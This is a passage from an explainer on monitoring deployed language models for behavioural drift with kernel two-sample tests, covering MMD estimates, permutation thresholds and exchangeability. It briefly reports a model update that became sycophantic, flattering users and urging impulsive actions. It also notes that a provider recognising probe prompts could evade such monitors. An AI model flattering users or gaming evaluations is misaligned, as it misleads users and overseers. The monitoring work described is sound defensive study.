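# Detecting Behavioural Drift in Deployed Language Models with Kernel Two-Sample Tests: Do Optimal Error Exponents Set the Sample Size?

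## What does it mean for a deployed language model to drift?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. Most people use such a model by sending prompts to a company's servers, through an app such as ChatGPT or a programming interface, and getting text back. The company can change what runs on those servers at any time, often without changing the model's name.

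Behavioural drift is a change over time in the distribution of a model's outputs to the same prompts. One way to look for it is to store some outputs while the model is still trustworthy, collect new ones later, and apply a two-sample test, which checks whether two samples came from the same distribution. Kernel two-sample tests, which use a function that scores how similar two outputs are, suit text well. Choosing how many outputs to collect is difficult because each one costs money and a small sample can miss a real change.

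For a fixed prompt x and fixed sampling settings, such as the temperature, a number that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens, every complete answer y has some probability P(y | x). Sending the prompt again draws another answer from the same distribution, so two different answers are not a sign of drift. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites an early drift study in which repeat runs of a single model version gave different results 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

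Drift in this sense also depends on the model's settings. Kaplan fine-tuned (trained further) a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights produced answers that shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice increased. Someone who sampled only with reasoning on would correctly report no drift for that setting.

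### Causes

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use nearly the same definition for an endpoint, meaning one model as served by one provider through a programming interface. They list many causes of drift. The provider may install new weights (the numbers that training produces), quantize the old ones (store them at lower precision to save money), or edit the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text). The serving software may also change, sometimes because of a bug, even if the weights and instructions do not.

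Such changes are routine. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent one fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names over two months, and recorded the code that OpenAI returned to identify the configuration behind each answer. The number of different codes per name ranged from 37 to 223. Four of the six names included a date, which developers commonly take as a promise that nothing will change. OpenAI does not document exactly what the code means, so these counts are evidence that configurations changed, but they do not show whether the answers changed too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes version-pinned endpoints, such as those with dated names, as largely unmonitored by third parties.

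### Two companies' accounts

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. Someone who sent ChatGPT the same prompt throughout the week would have sampled from at least three distributions.

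The cause was in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which rates answers and makes highly rated ones more likely. The update added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Before launch, the company's evaluations and a trial with a small group of users generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the deployment evaluations measured sycophancy. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively.

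Comparing whole output distributions is attractive in a case like this one because it doesn't require a list of faults drawn up in advance. It would probably also have flagged the other major GPT-4o updates. OpenAI counts five in about a year, all intended to change the model's personality and helpfulness.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, traces weeks of complaints about its Claude models that summer to three bugs in the serving infrastructure rather than to retraining. One sent some requests for Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. The third was a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration.

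The misrouting bug shows how hard a partial change is to catch. It began on August 5 with 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests and reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Write P for the normal distribution of answers, R for the distribution from the wrong servers and ε for the misrouted share. Users then received answers from the mixture

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR.

At ε = 0.008, a sample of 100 independent requests has a 45% chance of containing no misrouted answers, since 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45. Even a detector that recognised every misrouted answer would therefore miss the change almost half the time. At ε = 0.16, the chance of a sample with no misrouted answers is about one in 37 million. Real requests were less independent than this calculation assumes, because follow-ups to a misrouted request tended to go to the same wrong server.

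In April 2026 the company explained another run of complaints, this time about its coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again names three causes:

- From March 4 to April 7 the tool's default reasoning effort was medium instead of high.
- From March 26 to April 10 a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for over an hour.
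- From April 16 to April 20 the system prompt contained a line limiting the length of answers, and one evaluation later put its cost at 3% for two models.

None of this affected the programming interface, so a monitor sampling Claude there would have had no drift to detect, although the users who complained were right. Anyone testing Claude Code with a list of single questions would also have missed the deletion bug, because it appeared only after an hour's pause.

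### A change in the model or a change in the questions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made drift a public question. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions, at the same low temperature. GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average answer shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9, because the June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same task rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

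These comparisons show changes in the model because the questions stayed the same. Suppose a model refuses 30% of medical questions and 2% of all others. If medical questions make up 10% of its traffic, it refuses 4.8% of requests. If their share grows to 30%, it refuses 10.4%, even though the model has not changed. In logs of ordinary use, a change in the refusal rate can therefore come from the model, the mix of questions, or both.

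Using a fixed prompt set separates changes in the model from changes in the prompts it receives. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) formalises this set-up. Let π(x) be the probability of choosing prompt x from the set. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the model answered x with y when the reference sample was collected, and Q(y | x) the probability that it does so now. The reference sample then consists of prompt–answer pairs drawn with probability π(x)P(y | x), and the live sample of pairs drawn with probability π(x)Q(y | x). Because π is the same in both, the two distributions can differ only if the model's answer probabilities have changed for at least one prompt in the set.

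The comparison covers only the prompts used in the test, though these can sometimes reveal changes in how a model handles other kinds of text. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model lightly on computer code, their test could often detect the change from continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs. But a provider that recognises the prompts could tune a new model to answer them as the old one did, and Ristea and Mavroudis hold that no method based on probing can defeat an opponent who does this.

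### Detectable is not the same as harmful

Many readers took the prime-number result as proof that GPT-4 had got worse, but Narayanan and Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the first version of the study had asked only about primes. They tested both models on 500 composite numbers and concluded that neither had any real skill at identifying primes, because the March model nearly always guessed "prime" and the June model nearly always guessed "composite". The 84.0% and 51.1% accuracies come from a revised version of the study with equal numbers of primes and composites, in which the March model does look better. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites in their range, at least half of which are even.

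Both sides agree that the behaviour changed. Comparing distributions cannot show whether the change was a loss, because that depends on what one wanted from the model. Even if the model is just as capable, the change can hurt users, since software built around the old style of answer may stop working.

Harmless changes also set off alarms. When the monitoring system of Leshin and colleagues flagged one provider in December 2025, the provider confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also change the output distribution through temperature, default system prompts and repetition penalties, and argues that a fraud audit should therefore allow for a range of legitimate configurations. A drift monitor that compares an endpoint only with its own past does not allow for that range, so someone still has to investigate an alarm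 by reading the outputs.

### The choice between P = Q and P ≠ Q

The reference sample is drawn from a distribution P and the live sample from a distribution Q, with the same prompts and settings. The test chooses between two hypotheses, P = Q (no drift) and P ≠ Q (drift). It can err by reporting drift when P = Q or by missing drift when P ≠ Q.

A baker who suspects that the mill has changed its flour faces the same choice. She bakes ten loaves from the old sack and ten from the new one, knowing that loaves vary even when the flour does not. Returning unchanged flour because the new loaves happened to come out flat is a false alarm, and keeping changed flour because the loaves happened to look alike is a missed detection. She can avoid all false alarms by never returning a sack, but then she will miss every change.

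Statisticians usually deal with this by capping the false-alarm probability at a level α, then looking for the test that misses the fewest real changes. At a level of 0.05, the baker's rule may reject unchanged flour at most one time in twenty. The missed-detection probability, β, is the chance that the rule accepts flour that has changed, and the power is 1 − β. The statistician chooses α, but β depends on the sample size and on how large the change is. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Asymptotically Optimal One- and Two-Sample Testing with Kernels*, stress that no fixed sample size can guarantee a small β without some assumption about how P and Q differ, because the two can always be too close for a sample of that size to tell apart. A failure to reject is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, unless one also knows the test's power against changes of the size that matters.

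That calls for a measure of the size of a change. The one that governs error probabilities in large samples is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. In words: draw an output from P, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under P than under Q, and average over many draws. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. Zhu and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, which give bits, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

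If a model used to refuse a certain prompt 10% of the time and now refuses it 20% of the time, and we record only whether it refuses, then D(P‖Q) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037 nats, while D(Q‖P) ≈ 0.044 nats. The difference between the two directions can be much larger. If a bug puts Thai characters into 1% of answers and leaves the rest unchanged, and the old model never produced such text, then D(P‖Q) is only about 0.01, but D(Q‖P) is infinite, because a single corrupted answer proves that something has changed.

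The divergence over a set of prompts is the average of the per-prompt divergences, weighted by π. If the refusal rate changes on only one of 25 equally likely prompts, a divergence of 0.037 nats on that prompt gives an average of about 0.0015 nats.

Nobody outside the company can compute this number for a real endpoint, because the formula requires the probability of every possible answer and most endpoints return only text. Counting how often each answer occurs won't work either. Meta's Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10¹²⁷⁷ possible answers of 250 tokens, and a sample of ordinary size may contain no long answer more than once. A usable test therefore has to measure how similar the answers are.

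## How does a kernel two-sample test compare two sets of outputs?

If a model has not changed, one of its old outputs should resemble a new output about as much as it resembles another old one. A kernel two-sample test measures how far the outputs depart from this pattern and compares the result with what chance would produce. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues developed the version in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012) that Gao and colleagues later applied to language models.

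### From similarity scores to a distance

A kernel is a function k(y, y′) that scores how similar two outputs are. The simplest one for text, the exact-match kernel, scores 1 if the outputs are identical and 0 otherwise. A kernel must give the same score in either order, and it must satisfy a positivity condition: for any outputs y₁, y₂, … and any real numbers c₁, c₂, …,

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) ≥ 0.

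Schrab (2025) explains in *A Practical Introduction to Kernel Discrepancies* that this condition holds exactly when every output y can be assigned a feature vector φ(y) such that k(y, y′) is the inner product of φ(y) and φ(y′). For the exact-match kernel, φ(y) is a list with one place for each possible output, containing a 1 in the place for y and 0 everywhere else.

The mean embedding of P, written μ_P, is the average of φ(y) over outputs drawn from P. Despite the name it is not a text embedding, which is a vector that an encoder model assigns to a single text. Under exact match, μ_P is just the list of probabilities P(y). The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between μ_P and μ_Q, and its square is

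MMD²(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² = E k(A, A′) + E k(B, B′) − 2 E k(A, B),

where A and A′ are independent outputs from P, B and B′ are independent outputs from Q, and E means the average over many draws. In words: take the average similarity within the old distribution, add the average similarity within the new one, and subtract twice the average similarity between them. Nobody has to write down the feature vectors, which can be infinitely long, because the scores are enough.

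For the model whose refusal rate on one prompt rises from 10% to 20%, we can record only whether each output is a refusal. Two old outputs then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two new ones with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and an old and a new one with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The squared MMD is therefore 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02. Adding the squared changes in probability, 0.1² for refusals and 0.1² for answers, gives the same result.

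The positivity condition keeps this quantity from going negative. Suppose a grader scores a pair of answers 1 if they seem roughly the same and 0 otherwise, and it judges A similar to B and B similar to C, but A different from C. If the old model gives A or C with equal probability and the new one always gives B, the formula yields 0.5 + 1 − 2 = −0.5, which cannot be a squared distance. A plausible measure of similarity can therefore fail to be a kernel.

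The squared MMD and the Kullback–Leibler divergence can rank changes differently. A rise in refusals from 10% to 20% and a rise from 50% to 60% both give a squared MMD of 0.02, but the divergence D(P‖Q) is about 0.037 nats for the first and only 0.020 for the second. The two measures differ more for the bug that puts Thai characters into 1% of answers. D(Q‖P) is infinite, but the squared MMD is only 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002 if we record just whether an answer contains them. Gretton and colleagues acknowledge that adding up plain squared differences may not be the best choice when there are only a few possible outcomes. Pearson's chi-squared statistic, the classical alternative, gives more weight to differences in rare outcomes.

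The words "maximum mean" come from an equivalent definition. Consider every function f that assigns a number to each output and is a combination of the features with total weight (norm) at most 1. The MMD is the largest difference that any such f can produce between its average under P and its average under Q. The function that achieves the maximum, the witness function, is proportional to

E k(A, t) − E k(B, t),

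the average similarity of an output t to the old outputs minus its average similarity to the new ones. In the refusal example this comes to 0.1 for an answer and −0.1 for a refusal. The witness function is also useful after an alarm: someone who has to read the outputs can begin with the live ones for which it is most negative, since these are the most typical of the new behaviour and the least typical of the old.

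### Estimating the distance from samples

In practice we have only a reference sample a₁, …, aₙ and a live sample b₁, …, bₘ. The obvious estimate replaces each average over a distribution with an average over the sample:

MMD²_b = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(bᵢ, bⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(aᵢ, bⱼ).

This estimate is biased upwards, because the first two sums compare every output with itself. For a kernel that scores 1 for identical outputs, the bias is

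(1/n)(1 − E k(A, A′)) + (1/m)(1 − E k(B, B′)).

Suppose the refusal rate stays at 10%, so that the true squared MMD is zero. With ten outputs a side the biased estimate still averages 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.036, more than the 0.02 that a real rise to 20% would contribute. Leaving out the self-comparisons removes the bias:

MMD²_u = [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(aᵢ, aⱼ) + [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(bᵢ, bⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(aᵢ, bⱼ).

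Over many samples, this estimate averages out to the true squared MMD. A single value can be negative, so one cannot always take its square root to estimate the MMD itself. Either estimate works for a test, as long as the alarm threshold is set for that estimate.

The squared MMD is much easier to estimate than the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, point out that estimates of the divergence can converge arbitrarily slowly, depending on the distributions. With a bounded kernel, the error of the estimated MMD shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, whatever P and Q are.

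Both estimates compare every output with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with (n + m)². With 250 outputs a side there are 124,750 distinct pairs, and with 10,000 a side there are about 200 million. Gretton and colleagues also give an estimate whose computation grows in proportion to the sample size. It uses each output in one small group of comparisons, which suits streams of data too large to store, but it varies more from sample to sample. For someone who pays for each output, it is usually a worse choice, because it gets less information from each output to save on comparisons that take little compute.

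### The permutation procedure

To interpret an estimate of 0.03, we need to know how large the estimate tends to be when nothing has changed. The permutation procedure works this out from the samples. If P = Q, every way of assigning the labels "reference" and "live" to the outputs was equally likely. So we pool the outputs, shuffle the labels, recompute the estimate, and repeat. The p-value is the share of relabellings whose estimate is at least as large as the original estimate, and the test reports drift when the p-value is no more than α.

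Suppose a test compares four reference outputs, all answers, with four live outputs, all refusals. Under the exact-match kernel, the biased estimate is 1² + 1² = 2. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight outputs to label "reference". Only the real labelling and the one that swaps the two groups separate answers from refusals completely, so only these two give an estimate as large as 2. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029, and a test at level 0.05 signals drift.

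If one of the live outputs had been an answer instead of a refusal, the pool would have held three refusals. Ten of the 70 relabellings put all three on the same side, so the p-value would have been 10/70, or about 0.14, and the test would not have raised an alarm.

Swapping two groups of equal size doesn't change the estimate, so with four outputs in each group the p-value can't be below 2/70, or about 0.029. A test at level 0.01 therefore can't detect drift with samples this small, however large the change. With five outputs in each group, there are 252 relabellings and the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

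Larger samples have too many relabellings to try them all, about 9 × 10⁵⁸ for 100 outputs a side, so the test uses perhaps 1,000 drawn at random. This takes little computing. Shuffling the labels does not change the similarity between any two outputs, so the program computes the similarities once and repeats only the sums. The procedure keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen level as long as the labels are interchangeable when the model has not changed.

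Permutation works with other statistics too. *ASK-NN* (2026) presents a test based on nearest neighbours, with a formula for its false-alarm rate in large samples. The formula was not accurate enough on real text embeddings, so the paper adds a version that shuffles labels.

In most of their simulations, Gao and colleagues instead drew 1,000 pairs of fresh samples from the reference model and recorded the estimate for each pair. This method can give more power than permutation, but it needs many more reference outputs. Someone monitoring a closed endpoint would have to collect them all in advance, because the old model may be gone by the time anyone suspects a change.

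### Characteristic kernels

If the kernel gives two different distributions P and Q the same mean embedding, the test cannot distinguish them, however large the sample. A characteristic kernel gives every distribution a different mean embedding, so the MMD is zero only when P = Q. Gretton and colleagues give the example of a degree-two polynomial kernel applied to numbers, which is not characteristic. Its features capture only the mean and the variance, so it cannot separate two distributions that agree in both but differ in how heavy their tails are.

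For vectors, two common kernels are

Gaussian: k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / λ²)

Laplace: k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖₁ / λ),

where ‖u − v‖ is the ordinary distance, ‖u − v‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, and λ > 0 is a bandwidth that sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Both are characteristic.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues explain why by breaking a distribution down into waves, with broad features at low frequencies and fine detail at high ones. For a kernel that depends only on the difference u − v, the squared MMD is a weighted sum of the squared differences between P and Q at each frequency. If the kernel is also bounded and continuous, it is characteristic exactly when every band of frequencies has some weight. The Gaussian kernel gives every frequency some weight, but very little to the high ones.

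This is why a characteristic kernel guarantees less than it seems to. It ensures that a large enough sample will reveal any fixed change, but it does not limit how large that sample must be. The same authors show that, for a broad class of kernels and any positive number, however small, there are two plainly different distributions whose MMD is smaller than that number. The distributions they construct differ only in fine detail.

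The theorem of Zhu and colleagues on error exponents assumes a kernel that is bounded, continuous and characteristic, so it does not cover several of the kernels that people use on text.

### Kernels for text

A kernel for text can compare the tokens directly, or it can compare text embeddings.

| Kernel | Score for two outputs | Characteristic? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if identical, 0 otherwise | Yes | Nothing in principle, but it needs repeated outputs |
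| All substrings | Number of shared runs of tokens, counting repeats | Yes | Nothing in principle, but it is slow |
| Hamming | Number of positions with the same token | No | How tokens at different positions go together |
| Gaussian or Laplace on embeddings | Falls as the distance between the vectors grows | Yes, for the vectors | Whatever the encoder discards |
| Linear or cosine on embeddings | Inner product of the vectors, or cosine of the angle between them | No | Any change that leaves the average vector or average direction in place |

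The exact-match kernel is characteristic but often useless for long answers. If no two outputs in the pool are identical, the unbiased estimate is zero for the real labels and for every shuffle, so the p-value is 1 even if the company has replaced the model.

The all-substrings kernel counts the runs of consecutive tokens that two outputs share, so outputs that match only in part still get some credit. "The cat sat" and "the cat ran" share "the", "cat" and "the cat", so they score 3. Because the number of runs grows with the square of the length, an answer of 250 different tokens scores 31,375 against itself, while one of 50 scores 1,275. Long answers therefore dominate unless one rescales the scores. The kernel was also so slow to compute that Gao and colleagues had to run fewer simulations with it.

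The Hamming kernel pads the shorter of two outputs and counts the positions where their tokens match. Its mean embedding contains only the frequency of each token at each position. Suppose a model answers a request for a capital and its country with "Paris, France" half the time and "Rome, Italy" the other half. After an update, it answers "Paris, Italy" or "Rome, France" equally often. Every answer is now wrong, but the squared MMD is zero because each word is as frequent in its position as before. An update that only adds "Sure!" to the start of each answer can produce a large squared MMD, because it shifts every later token. Gao and colleagues knew that the kernel isn't characteristic but chose it because they expected quantization, watermarking and fine-tuning to change token frequencies in ways that a small sample would reveal.

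With text embeddings, a kernel can score two answers as similar when they mean much the same thing in different words. *ASK-NN* uses the multilingual-e5-large encoder in this way to compare human-written and machine-written texts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies the idea to incoming queries, comparing the embeddings of recent ones with those of ordinary ones to catch customers who are trying to copy a model through its API.

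The choice of kernel on the vectors still matters. With a linear kernel, the squared MMD is the squared distance between the average old embedding and the average new one. For example, one coordinate might measure how enthusiastic an answer is, with the old model always scoring 0 and the new one scoring −1 or +1 with equal probability. Both averages are 0, so the linear kernel gives a squared MMD of zero, while a Gaussian kernel with λ = 1 gives 0.77. A lower temperature could cause the reverse change, with answers bunching more tightly around the same average, and a linear kernel would not detect that either. The cosine kernel is the linear kernel applied to vectors scaled to length 1.

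Even a Gaussian kernel is characteristic only for distributions of vectors. If the encoder cuts off long inputs, two answers that differ only in the part cut off get the same vector, and no kernel applied afterwards can distinguish them.

A user can also choose a kernel that ignores some information. Gao and colleagues mention one that compares only whether answers pass an automatic check. A test with this kernel detects only changes in accuracy, which may be what the user wants. Another option is to learn a kernel from data.

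### Bandwidth

The bandwidth λ sets how far apart two outputs must be for the kernel to treat them as different. In the enthusiasm example, raising λ from 1 to 10 lowers the squared MMD from 0.77 to about 0.0003, because the kernel then scores −1, 0 and +1 as nearly identical. As λ grows without limit, every score approaches 1 and the estimate approaches zero. As λ shrinks towards zero, the Gaussian kernel turns into the exact-match kernel, which treats each output as similar only to itself. Schrab stresses that both limits hold whatever P and Q are, so a badly chosen bandwidth can hide a real difference even though the kernel is characteristic.

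A common compromise is the median heuristic, which sets λ to the median distance between outputs in the pooled sample. With the Gaussian formula above, a pair at the median distance scores e⁻¹, or about 0.37, and half of all pairs score higher. Gretton and colleagues recommend this choice only as a heuristic and describe how best to choose the bandwidth as an open research question.

They also worry that choosing λ from the same data being tested could distort the result. In their experiments, choosing it from a small held-out subset instead made no visible difference. This is mostly not a concern for a permutation test, since the median over the pool doesn't depend on how the outputs are labelled.

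When a sample of language model outputs covers many prompts, most pairs of outputs answer different prompts, so the median distance mainly reflects how far apart the topics are. A change of tone within each topic may be small compared with that distance. A drift monitor would probably work better if the median were taken only over pairs that answer the same prompt.

### Matching outputs by prompt

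Comparing an answer about cooking with an answer about tax law reveals little about drift. Gao and colleagues avoid it by multiplying the kernel by a second factor that is 1 when the two outputs answer the same prompt and 0 when they do not. If prompt x has probability π(x), the squared MMD over prompt–answer pairs becomes

Σₓ π(x)² MMD²ₓ,

where MMD²ₓ is the squared MMD between the old and new answers to prompt x. For K equally likely prompts this is the average of the per-prompt values, divided by K. Gao and colleagues leave out the division and work with the average itself. The test comes out the same, because a constant factor rescales the real estimate and every shuffled one alike.

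Matching outputs by prompt can reveal changes that cancel out when outputs are pooled. Suppose that refusals rise from 10% to 20% on one prompt and fall from 20% to 10% on another. The overall rate is 15% before and after, so a kernel that compares only whether outputs are refusals, and ignores the prompt, gives a squared MMD of zero. With matching, the squared MMD averaged over the two prompts is 0.02.

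But averaging dilutes a change confined to a few prompts, as it does with the divergence. If the same rise occurs on only one of 25 prompts, the average squared MMD is 0.02/25 = 0.0008.

Matching by prompt also requires far fewer comparisons. With 25 prompts and ten outputs per prompt on each side, only 4,750 of the 124,750 possible pairs contain two outputs for the same prompt. Each prompt needs at least two outputs per side, because the test compares similarity within each sample to similarity between samples, and similarity within a sample can't be measured from a single output.

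Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this design in *AgentProv* to check which model an endpoint is running. They give the model a request and several interchangeable tools, such as calendar programs under different names, and record which one it calls. Because each of their 20 prompts allows only a few outcomes, identical outputs are common and the exact-match kernel works well. They shuffle labels only within each prompt, so each side keeps 50 outputs per prompt, as in the real data. Gao and colleagues shuffle labels across the whole pool, which fits their design because they draw the prompts at random.

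The statistic in *AgentProv* is a sum with one term per prompt, so after an alarm one can see which prompts contributed most. *AgentProv* uses tool calls partly because a provider's system prompt rarely changes which tool a model picks. That helps in checking a model's identity, but a drift monitor built the same way would probably have missed OpenAI's overnight edit to ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025.

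## How is the false alarm rate kept at its level, in one test and over months?

A two-sample test has level α if it satisfies

Pr(alarm when both samples come from P) ≤ α, for every distribution P.

Keeping the false alarm rate at its level for every distribution is hard because someone monitoring an endpoint does not know how the unchanged model distributes its answers, and chance moves the estimated MMD by a different amount for different distributions. The threshold has to work for a model that refuses 10% of the time, for one that refuses half the time, and for one that never gives the same answer twice.

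### The distribution-free threshold

One solution is to calculate a threshold high enough for any P. Suppose the kernel's scores lie between 0 and K, and take the square root of the biased estimate as the estimated MMD. If the model has not changed, a bound due to Gretton and colleagues says that this estimate exceeds

2√(K/n) + 2√(K/m) + t

with probability at most 2 exp(−t²nm / [2K(n + m)]). Setting this probability equal to α and solving for t gives the threshold that Zhu and colleagues use:

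γ = 2√(K/n) + 2√(K/m) + √(2 ln(2/α) (K/n + K/m)).

With n = m, K = 1 and α = 0.05, this is (4 + 2√(ln 40))/√n, or about 7.84/√n. (Their paper uses logarithms to base 2 elsewhere, but the bound calls for the natural logarithm here.)

The threshold keeps the false alarm rate at or below its set level for every sample size and needs no shuffling, but it is very high. With K = 1 the MMD cannot exceed √2, so with 30 or fewer outputs per side the test can never raise an alarm, even if a model that used to answer everything now refuses everything. A permutation test can detect that change with four outputs per side.

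The distribution-free threshold is worse at detecting smaller changes. When refusals rise from 10% to 20%, the MMD is √0.02, or about 0.14, and the threshold falls to that value only at about 3,070 outputs a side. For a model that refuses 10% of the time throughout, a normal approximation puts the correct 5% threshold at about 1.18/√n, which falls to 0.14 at about 70 outputs a side. In this example, the distribution-free threshold corresponds to a gap of 13 standard errors between the two refusal rates, so false alarms would practically never happen.

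When n = m, the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD has a similar threshold of (4K/√n)√(ln(1/α)), or about 6.92/√n. This threshold is the lower of the two for samples under about 80 outputs a side, but it falls to 0.02 only at about 120,000 outputs a side.

A distribution-free threshold is a poor choice for a working monitor. Zhu and colleagues agree that such thresholds are generally too conservative, but they use one because their proof about missed detections needs a threshold that is certain to shrink to zero as the samples grow.

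### Permutation and exchangeability

A permutation threshold adapts to P because it is computed from the outputs themselves. It requires the pooled outputs to be exchangeable when the model has not changed, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution the same. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. If the outputs are exchangeable, every labelling of the pool is equally likely to be the real one, so the estimate from the real labelling falls in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for any kernel, sample size and number of dimensions.

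It also works when the program tries only some of the relabellings, provided it counts the real one among them. With B random shuffles, the p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles with an estimate at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

Song (2026) notes in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* that this p-value is valid in finite samples, though it can be conservative. Suppose a model refuses half the time, and the test compares four outputs from each side, recording only whether each is a refusal. At level 0.05, it raises an alarm only if all the outputs on one side are refusals and all those on the other are answers. This happens by chance once in 128 tests, or about 0.8% of the time.

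Exchangeability can fail when the samples contain several outputs per prompt. For example, a model might always refuse 10% of prompts and never refuse the rest. The reference and live samples each contain ten outputs for each of ten random prompts, with no prompts in common. If the model refuses one of the reference prompts and none of the live ones, the reference sample has ten refusals and the live sample has none. Shuffling the 200 outputs individually gives a p-value of 0.0015, although one sample contains exactly one refused prompt and the other contains none 27% of the time. Overall, this test has a false alarm rate of about 51% at a nominal level of 5%.

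The remedy is to shuffle whole prompts, keeping the ten outputs for each prompt together. Song likewise advises shuffling whole patient records, rather than single measurements, when testing for change across successive patients.

If both sides use the same prompts, shuffling across the pool instead makes the p-value too large. Suppose each model gives ten outputs for each of ten prompts. The old model always refuses one prompt, and the new model also refuses a second one half the time, so the old model has 10 refusals and the new model has 15. Shuffling all 200 outputs gives a p-value of about 0.39, while shuffling within each prompt gives 0.03. The first is larger because shuffling across the pool can split the always-refused prompt's 20 outputs unevenly between the sides, whereas the real design always puts ten on each.

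Conversations raise a similar problem, since each turn depends on the ones before it. Song simulated 1,000 sequences of 120 numbers in which neighbours had a correlation of 0.5 and the distribution never changed. When the 5% threshold was set by shuffling individual numbers, a search for a change raised a false alarm in 48.8% of the sequences. Shuffling intact blocks of five numbers lowered that rate to 10.4%, and blocks of 20 lowered it to 4.5%. But the search detected a real shift 70.4% of the time with blocks of five and 22.0% of the time with blocks of 20, which leave only six blocks to rearrange. A monitor that samples conversations should therefore treat each conversation as one observation, and a hundred turns are likely to carry less information than a hundred separate answers.

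A changed mix of prompts also makes the labels unequal. In the earlier example, a larger share of medical questions raised an unchanged model's refusal rate from 4.8% to 10.4%. A test that records refusals in 500 outputs per side from ordinary traffic would report a change about 92% of the time. A fixed prompt set prevents this kind of false alarm.

Song points out a less obvious case, in which each observation is itself an estimate. Suppose a monitor stores the average text embedding of ten answers to each prompt, and someone later reduces the number to five. The new averages will vary more, so a good test will detect a difference even if the model has not changed.

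### A normal approximation

The usual MMD estimate has no standard table of thresholds because, when the model has not changed, its large-sample distribution is an infinite weighted sum of chi-squared variables whose weights depend on the unknown P. In *A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test*, Chatterjee and Ramdas (2025) alter the statistic so that a threshold from the normal distribution works.

They arrange the outputs in pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ), one old and one new, and compare each pair with all the earlier ones:

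hᵢ = (1/i) Σ_{j<i} [k(aᵢ, aⱼ) + k(bᵢ, bⱼ) − k(aᵢ, bⱼ) − k(aⱼ, bᵢ)].

The test statistic is

η = Σ hᵢ / √(Σ hᵢ²),

where both sums run from i = 2 to n. At α = 0.05 the test raises an alarm if η exceeds 1.645.

This works because hᵢ measures how well a witness function estimated from the earlier pairs separates the next pair. If P = Q, the old and new outputs in that pair are interchangeable, so hᵢ averages zero whatever the earlier pairs were. The running total of the hᵢ is then a martingale, so η is approximately normal by a central limit theorem for martingales.

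The level holds only in the limit of large samples. In simulations with 200 outputs in each sample and between 10 and 500 dimensions, η was close to normally distributed. The theorem does not cover a bandwidth chosen from the data, such as by the median heuristic, but the simulations used that heuristic without visible harm. The test had slightly less power than a permutation test with 200 shuffles.

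This method is faster because the program computes one statistic instead of hundreds, but the speed matters little when the outputs cost more than the computing. The result also depends on the order of the pairs, so two people who sort the same outputs differently can reach different conclusions.

### Testing every day

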